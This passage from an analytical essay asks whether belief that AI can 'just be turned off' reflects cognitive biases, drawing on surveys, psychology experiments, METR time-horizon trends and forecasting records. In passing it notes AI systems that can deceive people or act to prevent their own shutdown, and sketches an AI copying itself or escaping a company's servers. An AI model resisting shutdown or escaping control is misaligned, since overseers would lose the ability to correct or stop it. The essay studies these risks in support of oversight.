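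The wording is also ambiguous. "Our AIs" could mean today's chatbots, which companies can turn off, or much more capable systems that don't exist yet. Some people who agreed may have been thinking of the chatbots, and some who disagreed may have objected only to the word "always".

### Tools and agents

Participants who agreed with the off-switch statement also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People who hold the contrasting view, which he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

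The two groups also differ on when to build artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. People who expect control to be easy have less reason to delay, but people eager to build the technology also have a motive to believe they can control it.

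The clusters are loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many participants also held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people overstate those risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Experts in the first cluster may believe AI can simply be turned off because of a technical assumption, that AI is a tool without goals and so has no reason to resist. That would fit the view that bias explains little of the disagreement. But a program without goals can still be hard to stop, as Knight Capital's staff found.

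Each side also thinks the other has misunderstood the problem. When Field asked participants for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one named the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. Another named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films.

### Whether ignorance explains the belief

Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the participants who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed with the off-switch statement, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that experts who doubt the danger may do so more because they don't know the safety research than because they disagree with it.

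People's beliefs about control could also affect what they learn about it. Someone who doubts that people can always turn AI off has more reason to read about how to supervise it than someone who is confident they can. Those who read about it also learn the vocabulary from writers who think control is hard. Similarly, people who can define astrological terms are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that everyone else rejects it out of ignorance.

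The comparison also depends on a handful of answers. Only 23% of participants knew the concept that well, or 20 to 26 people, depending on how many answered the question. The 15% of them who agreed are three or four people. The seven safety researchers were probably all in this group. Without them, the share who agreed would be about 22%, and the gap with the rest would narrow from 26 points to about 19.

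Field also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a critic could just as fairly blame their worry on ignorance. To find out whether knowledge changes the belief, researchers would have to teach some people about scalable oversight and not others. Field gave his participants short articles about AI to read, but saw no clear change in their answers.

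### Whether the public holds the belief

The AI Policy Institute asked American voters whether they wanted an off switch, but not whether they thought one would work. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked a more closely related question in a poll of 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October. In that poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would one day become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and only 10% thought this "not likely at all".

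Those answers suggest that most Americans do not hold the off-switch belief, but the answers may not reflect firm opinions. The pollsters asked about five predictions, and a majority rated each one as likely. For example, 61% said AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have said both that AI would likely never surpass human intelligence and that it would likely become too advanced for people to control.

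Those two predictions are in tension, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because a system could escape control without being cleverer than people in general. The question had no "not sure" option, although many others in the poll did, so people without an opinion had to pick a side. Of the 63% who thought a loss of control was likely, most chose "somewhat likely" rather than "very likely".

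The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,000 American adults from the same autumn. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the fuller results. Respondents went through a list of abilities and said whether AI already had each one or when it might. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

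Not knowing this is different from believing that control is easy. Someone who had never heard of the shutdown tests could still expect future systems to escape. Anyone who thought AI would gain the ability within two or three years also gave a wrong answer.

Bryson Gillette then divided people by the number of abilities they had judged correctly. Among high scorers, 77% thought the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. This comparison is partly circular as evidence that knowledge makes people more worried, because the score included the question about shutdown. People who thought AI could resist being turned off earned a point, and they would naturally worry more about control. Before answering, respondents had also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that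 critics warned of extreme risks.

The pattern was different for people's ratings of their own knowledge. Of those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of those with low quiz scores. The first group may have overrated what they knew, or known things the quiz did not cover. Online surveys also attract some careless respondents, who may claim expertise and then agree with whatever statement comes next.

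Two surveys from 2023 also suggest that only a minority expects control to be easy. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found that 27% of American adults trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why. Of the 31.2% who disagreed, 8.8% (about 2.7% of everyone surveyed) wrote that AI would remain under human control.

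Many of them thought AI could only do what people programmed it to do. One, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, could not see "why the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". The more common objections were that other problems mattered more, that AI would not cause extinction, and that it was not a threat yet.

The 2.7% is a low estimate of how many people hold the belief, because respondents wrote down whatever came to mind and the researchers did not analyse the comments of those who agreed. The 37% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who thought a loss of control unlikely are a rough upper limit, since some of them may expect AI never to become that advanced. The 35% of Field's experts who agreed with his statement are near the top of this range, so there is no sign that the public is more likely than experts to hold the belief. A proper comparison would require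 polling the public on Field's statement.

### The illusion of control

If most people expect AI to escape control, a bias that everyone shares cannot fully explain the belief that AI can simply be turned off, though it might still explain why some people hold that belief. The bias usually suggested is the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer named in a 1975 paper.

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each. Half chose their own ticket and the others were given one. When asked on the morning of the draw how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen it asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, people bet on drawing a higher card than their opponent. They bet about 16 cents against a nervous, badly dressed man and 11 cents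 against a confident one, although the opponent's manner could not affect the cards.

Langer concluded that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features they associate with skill, such as choice or competition. The lottery prices are indirect evidence for this, because a person might also ask for more money if they liked the picture on the ticket or would regret selling a winner they had picked themselves.

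In the meta-analysis that Critch cited, Paul Presson and Victor Benassi (1996) found the effect across many kinds of task. It was larger when researchers measured people's belief that they could predict an outcome than when they measured people's belief that they could control it. Someone may feel able to guess how a die will land without thinking they can make it land that way.

Later experiments have given this idea less support, especially those with real money at stake. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2010) reported that people preferred to roll the die themselves when it decided the result of an investment, but didn't invest more when they rolled it. The preference disappeared when they had to pay to roll it. Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto (2016) let some people choose their lottery or start the draw, and found no effect on their bets or on how likely they thought they were to win.

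Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons ran the largest test, publishing 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in 2021. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to win. When it did, it was because some of them already believed, mistakenly, that one option was luckier, and choosing let them take it.

A 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson may be more relevant to the belief that AI can simply be turned off. Students decided whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and judged how much control they had over the light. When it came on often, students who were not depressed thought they had a good deal of control, even though the button did nothing. An operator supervising a well-behaved AI system could make the same mistake and credit the good behaviour to the supervision.

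Applying these findings to AI is an inference. Langer's office workers held their own lottery tickets, and Alloy and Abramson's students pressed the button themselves. But most people who say "we can just turn it off" will never operate the switch, and by "we" they mean a company's staff. The illusion of control therefore explains overconfidence among developers and operators better than it explains the same belief among the public.

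### People can also underestimate their control

In 2011, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore pointed out a problem with the earlier experiments. Nobody controls a lottery, so anyone who misjudges their control over one can only overestimate it. Gino and her colleagues gave people computer tasks in which their real control varied. People with little control overestimated it, as in earlier studies, but people with a lot of control underestimated it.

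Limited information would produce this pattern without any wish to feel in charge. Suppose people have no idea how reliable a button is, so they begin with a guess of 50% and then move halfway towards the true rate as they try it out. Their estimate is

estimate = (50% + true rate) ÷ 2.

If an off button works 10% of the time, people will guess 30%, and if it works 90% of the time, they will guess 70%. The first guess is too high and the second too low for the same reason, much like the guesses about causes of death that Gigerenzer reinterpreted.

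Nobody can tell whether people overestimate their control over AI without first knowing how much control they have. People may underestimate their control over a chatbot that runs only on its owner's servers, and overestimate it for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. The 63% of Americans who expect AI to escape could be making either mistake.

Underestimating how much control people have can also be dangerous. An operator who doubts that the stop button works may waste time looking for another solution, or never press it.

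### The illusion of explanatory depth

A rival explanation is that people think they understand shutdown better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, described this kind of error in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rated their understanding again.

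The second ratings were lower, because people had discovered gaps in what they knew. The ratings fell again after people answered a question that tested their understanding, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil found much less overconfidence about facts, such as capital cities, and about procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. People often test themselves on facts and procedures, but they seldom have to explain how a device such as a toilet works. The illusion was also stronger for devices with more visible parts, perhaps because people mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they worked.

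An off switch could easily produce this illusion. Everyone has used one, and "turn it off" sounds like a complete plan. Writing out the steps would require explaining how to meet each of the six conditions for a successful shutdown. Unlike the illusion of control, this illusion would affect people who have no switch of their own. It might also help explain why the self-described experts in the Future of Life Institute survey resembled people with low scores.

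But people who notice that they can't explain something don't always change their minds. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that Americans took more moderate positions on policies such as carbon trading after trying to explain how the policies would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the test three times and reported in 2021 that people's ratings of their own understanding fell again, but their political positions did not become more moderate. Someone could likewise discover that they don't know how a company would shut down an AI system and still feel sure that it could.

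### How to test the two explanations on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested either mechanism on people's beliefs about shutting down AI. A study by Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) comes closest. Non-technical participants studied explanations of an AI model's individual predictions, and felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it. But the study did not cover stopping a model.

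An experiment on shutdown would need two parts. In the first, people would try to stop a simulated AI agent with a button that works 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Half would press the button themselves, and each of the others would watch a recording of one of these people's attempts, so both groups would see the same results. After five attempts, everyone would estimate how many of the next hundred would work.

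In the second part, participants would read about a more realistic system, such as an agent that pays a bank's suppliers. They would rate how well they understood how the bank could shut it down, and estimate the chance that the bank could do so within an hour. A third of them would then explain step by step how the shutdown would work, a third would explain how it could fail, and the rest would list reasons for their opinion. Everyone would then answer both questions again. The proposed explanations for why people expect control to be easy predict different results.

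| Explanation | Result with the button | Result after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Those who press it give higher estimates than those who watch | No difference between the groups |
| Limited information | Both groups guess too high at 10% and too low at 90% | No difference between the groups |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | No difference between pressing and watching | Those who explain the shutdown feel they understand it less well and become less sure of it |

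More than one of these could be true. The group that explains a failure is needed because people who feel certain that AI would escape may also be unable to describe how. If explaining lowers their confidence too, the illusion makes both sides overconfident and isn't evidence that only optimists are mistaken.

To check the first estimates, the bank would have to rehearse the shutdown and time it. Lower confidence would not show that the estimates were wrong, since a person can be right that a lock will hold without knowing how it works.

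## Whether people underestimate fast growth

If a bank rehearses shutting down its AI system, the result may not apply to a much more capable successor. People's confidence in their control over AI therefore depends partly on how fast they expect it to improve. They may underestimate that pace, because studies since the 1970s have found that people underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, an error known as exponential growth bias.

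### How people misjudge exponential growth

Suppose a quantity starts at *V* and grows by a fraction *r* in each period. After *t* periods it reaches

true value = *V* × (1 + *r*)^*t*.

A debt of $100 that grows by 10% a year reaches about $673 after 20 years. Someone who added the first year's $10 twenty times would expect only $300.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who studied how people judge growing pollution, proposed a formula for people's intuitive answers in 1975:

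perceived value = *a* × *V* × (1 + *r*)^(*b* × *t*).

The weight *b* is 1 for someone who judges growth correctly and smaller for someone who underestimates it. At a weight of 0.5, a person treats 30 days of growth like 15. The multiplier *a* is at least 1 and allows for an upward adjustment that partly corrects the shortfall. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used a simpler version in 2009, with *a* fixed at 1, to study household finances. They described the bias as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions".

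Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) took the idea of a straight line more literally. In their formula, people's answers are a mixture of the correct value and the value that straight-line growth would give:

perceived value = *w* × *V* × (1 + *r*)^*t* + (1 − *w*) × *V* × (1 + *r* × *t*).

Here *w* is the weight on the correct value. It is 1 for an accurate person and 0 for someone who treats growth as entirely linear. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that these formulas only predict people's answers and needn't describe how people reach them.

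Schonger and Sele ran an experiment in March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 had put exponential growth in the news. They asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities and none in subjects such as mathematics or physics, to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease and estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer for both groups is about a million. Participants also answered a question about slower growth.

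Solving Stango and Zinman's version of the formula for *b* gives the weight implied by each median answer:

*b* = ln(median answer ÷ 974) ÷ ln(correct answer ÷ 974),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied weight *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 0.39 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 0.80 |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
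| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 1.05 |

When growth was 26% a day, the median student answered as if 12 days had passed instead of 30. When growth was described in doubling times, the error was much smaller, and at the slower rate it disappeared. The weight therefore depends on the speed of growth and the wording, and is not a fixed trait of the person.

How bad the students' underestimation looks also depends on the formula. Straight-line growth at 26% a day would produce about 8,600 cases, so Levy and Tasoff's formula gives the first two median answers weights of only 0.006 and 0.25. Both formulas show that the students underestimated fast growth, but by very different amounts.

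Participants also estimated how many infections the country could avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. People who underestimate fast growth may therefore also underestimate the benefit of slowing it.

Most students in both groups thought that most other participants had answered too low (83% in the growth-rate group and 91% in the doubling-time group). Awareness alone didn't keep them from making the same error, though Joris Lammers and colleagues had more success in correcting it that year. Berg, Lungu and colleagues note in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022) that people with advanced training in mathematics also show the bias, and that many people overrate their ability to estimate such growth.

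### METR's time horizons

To apply these findings to AI, researchers need a quantity that grows. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is shorter because the model must succeed four times out of five.

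To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks for which it has human times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = e^*x* ÷ (1 + e^*x*).

In this formula, *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel, so the probability of success is σ(0), or one half.

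A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take an expert five hours. This doesn't mean that the model runs for five hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in an afternoon.

METR's original report in 2025 found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on more long tasks, with a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days for models released since 2023 (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a later fit with a recent doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

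A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years (2^5.1, since three years contain 5.1 seven-month periods). Someone who assumes the horizon gains the same amount every seven months would expect about 6-fold growth (1 + 5.1). With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would grow about 360-fold in three years. A forecaster who understands exponential growth perfectly but uses the old seven-month doubling time would then be wrong by a factor of ten, a larger error than linear extrapolation produces on the seven-month trend.

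A chart's scale can mislead people. METR's trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value, and a steepening curve on an ordinary one. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 Lithuanian students charts of made-up disease data on one scale or the other. Only 42% of those with the logarithmic chart read a value off it correctly, compared with 86% of those with the ordinary chart. But 96% of the logarithmic group correctly predicted which of two countries a third would come to resemble, compared with 60% of the other group. When estimating the number of future cases, students guessed too low from the ordinary chart and too high from the logarithmic one. Someone forecasting AI progress could make either mistake with the same data, depending on the scale.

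The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same.

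### What forecasters expected

Forecasts with known outcomes are better evidence about AI than experiments on how people judge the growth of disease or debt. In 2021 Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests by the middle of 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the best score was about 67%. The best score on video recognition was also slightly higher than they expected. But they overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the system, where they expected 70% and the best score was 67%.

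The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger record of forecasts, made in 2022. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those outcomes. Four of the questions were about AI advances that later happened. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result.

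| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Both groups failed to predict it, and the superforecasters were further off. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

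The same people overestimated progress in other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. If they were generally unable to imagine fast growth, they would have underestimated carbon removal too.

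Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the algorithm either. The algorithm did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

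The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

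On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already more than the public had expected by December and most of the way to the other two forecasts.

Forecasts of more distant milestones have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers about when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held one year before. Well-calibrated forecasters should revise their dates in both directions over time, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier should do so at once. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggest that the old ones were too late. But Sarma and colleagues note that changes of wording can move such estimates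 by 10 to 15 years, and that too few forecasts can be checked yet to measure calibration.

### When forecasters expected too much

AI forecasts have also been far too optimistic. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but Tesla didn't begin carrying passengers in a small robotaxi service until June 2025. Cars that handled ordinary roads well still made dangerous mistakes in rare situations, and a taxi has to drive safely almost every time. METR's figures show a similar gap between ability and reliability. According to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it reached 80% only on tasks that take them 25 minutes.

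That result disappointed some people who had expected faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt recalled seeing fairly good arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Horizons had grown faster that year than their historical rate, but without any very large jump.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research, also overestimated how fast horizons would grow. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

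In November 2026, nineteen months after *AI 2027* was published, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up put the world five months ahead of the scenario, and called it "very unexpected". The team's horizon curve had risen too fast, but the team later expected slower research progress than occurred, so a bias that always pushes forecasts in the same direction can't easily explain its record.

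### Whether growth is levelling off

A forecaster can also expect slower progress because growth rarely stays exponential forever. Bacteria eventually run out of food, and new products out of customers. Such growth often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, stops speeding up at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then levels off.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. Their formula is

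*h* = γ × σ(δ₁ × *d* + δ₂),

where *d* is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the speed of growth and δ₂ sets its timing. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had tried an S-curve too, but had found an inflection point far in the future.

The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted it to minimise that error and gave it an extra parameter. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so it counted a twofold miss equally for weak and strong models. Squared error on the horizons themselves depends almost entirely on the few newest models. Neither team had tested its curve on models released afterwards.

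Their second formula treats a model's ability as the product of its basic skill and its "reasoning", the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

In a model by Ge and colleagues, AI's basic skill and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the two are multiplied together. The product can look exponential for longer than either curve alone, because one can keep rising as the other levels off. They put the inflection points at November 2024 for basic skill and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and called for new data to decide between the two.

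The new data count heavily against the simple S-curve. Leading models had 50% horizons of around two hours in the summer of 2025, so if the curve was halfway to its ceiling in June, that ceiling can't have been much above four hours. By February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is above four. METR had also changed its set of tasks by then, but this made little difference to its estimate for the previous leading model.

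The second formula is harder to test because the slowdown it predicts should have begun only in mid-2026. So far there is no sign of it on tasks with answers a computer can check. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from that November, extended METR's measurements to much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

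The evidence that research itself has sped up is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

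These results refute the dates more than the idea of S-curves that build on one another. If AI systems are now speeding up research, this speedup could be the kind of breakthrough Ge and colleagues said would keep growth going.

Progress also looks slower on work that is hard to check. In METR's November update, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

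*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that the charts overstate what AI can do. It compares the task lengths extrapolated from models' test scores with the lengths of tasks AI actually completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

If both grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's recent pace. Naam argues the gap is widening, which would mean the delay is growing too. His figures cover only a few months at two companies, and he compares them with extrapolations rather than horizons METR measured. They are still a good reason not to treat growth on test tasks as growth in useful work.

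### Why low forecasts need not come from this bias

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Their forecasts often point to causes other than the tendency to underestimate exponential growth that people show in experiments.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, based her forecast on an explicit exponential trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the longest 50% horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. Horizons had historically doubled a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Only weeks later, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours.

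Her first forecast was probably too low because she assumed too long a doubling time. Starting from five hours, doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, while doubling every 131 days gives about 35. Both calculations assume exponential growth, but the forecaster has to judge whether a few recent models show a new trend or just a lucky run.

The expert panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 also fit an out-of-date trend. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours in late April and doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. Doubling every 131 days gives 5.8 hours. Adding 1.5 hours every seven months gives 3.3 hours, so assuming straight-line growth instead of seven-month doubling would hardly change the forecast over such a short time.

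Exponential growth bias is easier to detect over longer periods. The panel also predicted when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The seven-month trend implies the autumn of 2027, while linear growth of 1.5 hours every seven months would take until late 2028. The median superforecaster said 2028, which fits linear growth fairly well, but the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037, both later than even linear growth implies. The experts must have expected progress to slow, or used some other method. Many members of the public had probably never heard of time horizons before they answered.

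Expecting a slowdown can be reasonable, because computer chips, electricity and money are limited. Ge and colleagues also gave a specific argument for why gains from reasoning might run out. A forecaster who agreed with them would have made the same prediction as someone who assumes growth is linear, but for a better reason.

A better test would borrow Schonger and Sele's method. Researchers could describe METR's trend to some people as doubling every 129 days and to the rest as growing by about 18% a month, which is the same rate. They could then ask everyone to estimate the result after three years, assuming that the trend continues. If those who saw the monthly rate gave much lower answers, exponential growth bias would be affecting judgements about AI. Without the instruction to assume that the trend continues, a low answer could just mean that the person expects a slowdown.

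METR reports its results as doubling times, a wording that led to smaller errors in the Swiss experiment. People who follow its work closely may therefore be less prone to the bias than those who only hear that AI is "improving quickly".

### From faster progress to greater danger

People who underestimate AI's progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that more capable systems create larger risks, because an AI that writes better code might also write code to copy itself. That is a good reason to expect some risks to grow with capability, though not necessarily at the same rate.

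A probability cannot keep doubling, since a 2% risk would pass 100% after six doublings. The number of accidents could keep doubling, depending on safety as well as capability. If companies give AI agents seven times as much work each year, and the chance that a task causes serious damage falls to a seventh of what it was the year before, the number of accidents stays the same. If that chance only halves, the number of accidents grows to three and a half times the previous year's.

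Risk can also rise faster than capability. Suppose escaping from a company's servers would take a human expert 200 hours. An AI system that goes from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is hardly more dangerous, but one that goes from 100-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks may suddenly be able to escape. METR's chart would show one doubling in each case.

The tournament gives little evidence that people who forecast progress more accurately are more worried. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts both to the AI advances that happened and to human extinction. But across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Few of those questions were about AI, so the tournament could have missed a link specific to AI forecasts.

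More directly, fast growth leaves people less time to react. In the two years a government might take to pass a law on AI, horizons would grow about 11-fold if they doubled every seven months, and about 50-fold if they doubled every 129 days. A law written for the systems that existed at the start might end up covering systems that its drafters had never tried to switch off.

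## Whether people underestimate failures in complex systems

A law that requires an off switch helps only if someone can use the switch when it is needed. For that, all six conditions for a successful shutdown must hold, from noticing the problem in time to the harm ending when the system stops. A manager who thinks each condition is very likely to hold may feel almost as sure about all six together. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement with marbles, car engines and simulated towns, and found that most participants were too confident.

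### Conjunctive and disjunctive events

A conjunctive event happens only if several things all happen. For example, a relay team finishes cleanly only if every runner holds on to the baton. A disjunctive event happens if at least one of several things happens, as when a chain breaks because one link gives way. A successful shutdown is conjunctive and a failed one is disjunctive, since one unmet condition is enough to cause failure.

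In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people pairs of bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw.

| Type of event | Red marbles in the bag | The bet wins if | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | one draw is red | 50% |
| Conjunctive | 90% | all seven draws are red | 48% (0.9^7) |
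| Disjunctive | 10% | at least one of seven draws is red | 52% (1 − 0.9^7) |

Most people preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and the simple bet to the disjunctive one, so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust it too little. People start from the 90% chance of a single red marble and don't come down far enough for seven in a row. With the disjunctive bet, they start from 10% and don't go up far enough.

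The bets differed by only two percentage points, so choosing the wrong one cost almost nothing, and the experiment doesn't show how far off people's estimates were. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured the size of the error in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. They had 29 students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watch a computer draw marbles from five coloured boxes. The students then estimated the chance of getting both a particular kind of marble from one box and a particular kind from another. On average, their estimates were 18 percentage points too high.

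More experience of the boxes made the students better at ranking the combinations from least to most likely, but their estimates were still 17 points too high. Nilsson and colleagues found that most students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving extra weight to the lower one, when they should have multiplied them. Their formula is

estimate = β × lower probability + (1 − β) × higher probability,

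where β is the weight on the lower probability, which they set at 0.8. For probabilities of 50% and 80%, the formula gives 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. In a second experiment, students had memory aids for the separate probabilities, and they overestimated less.

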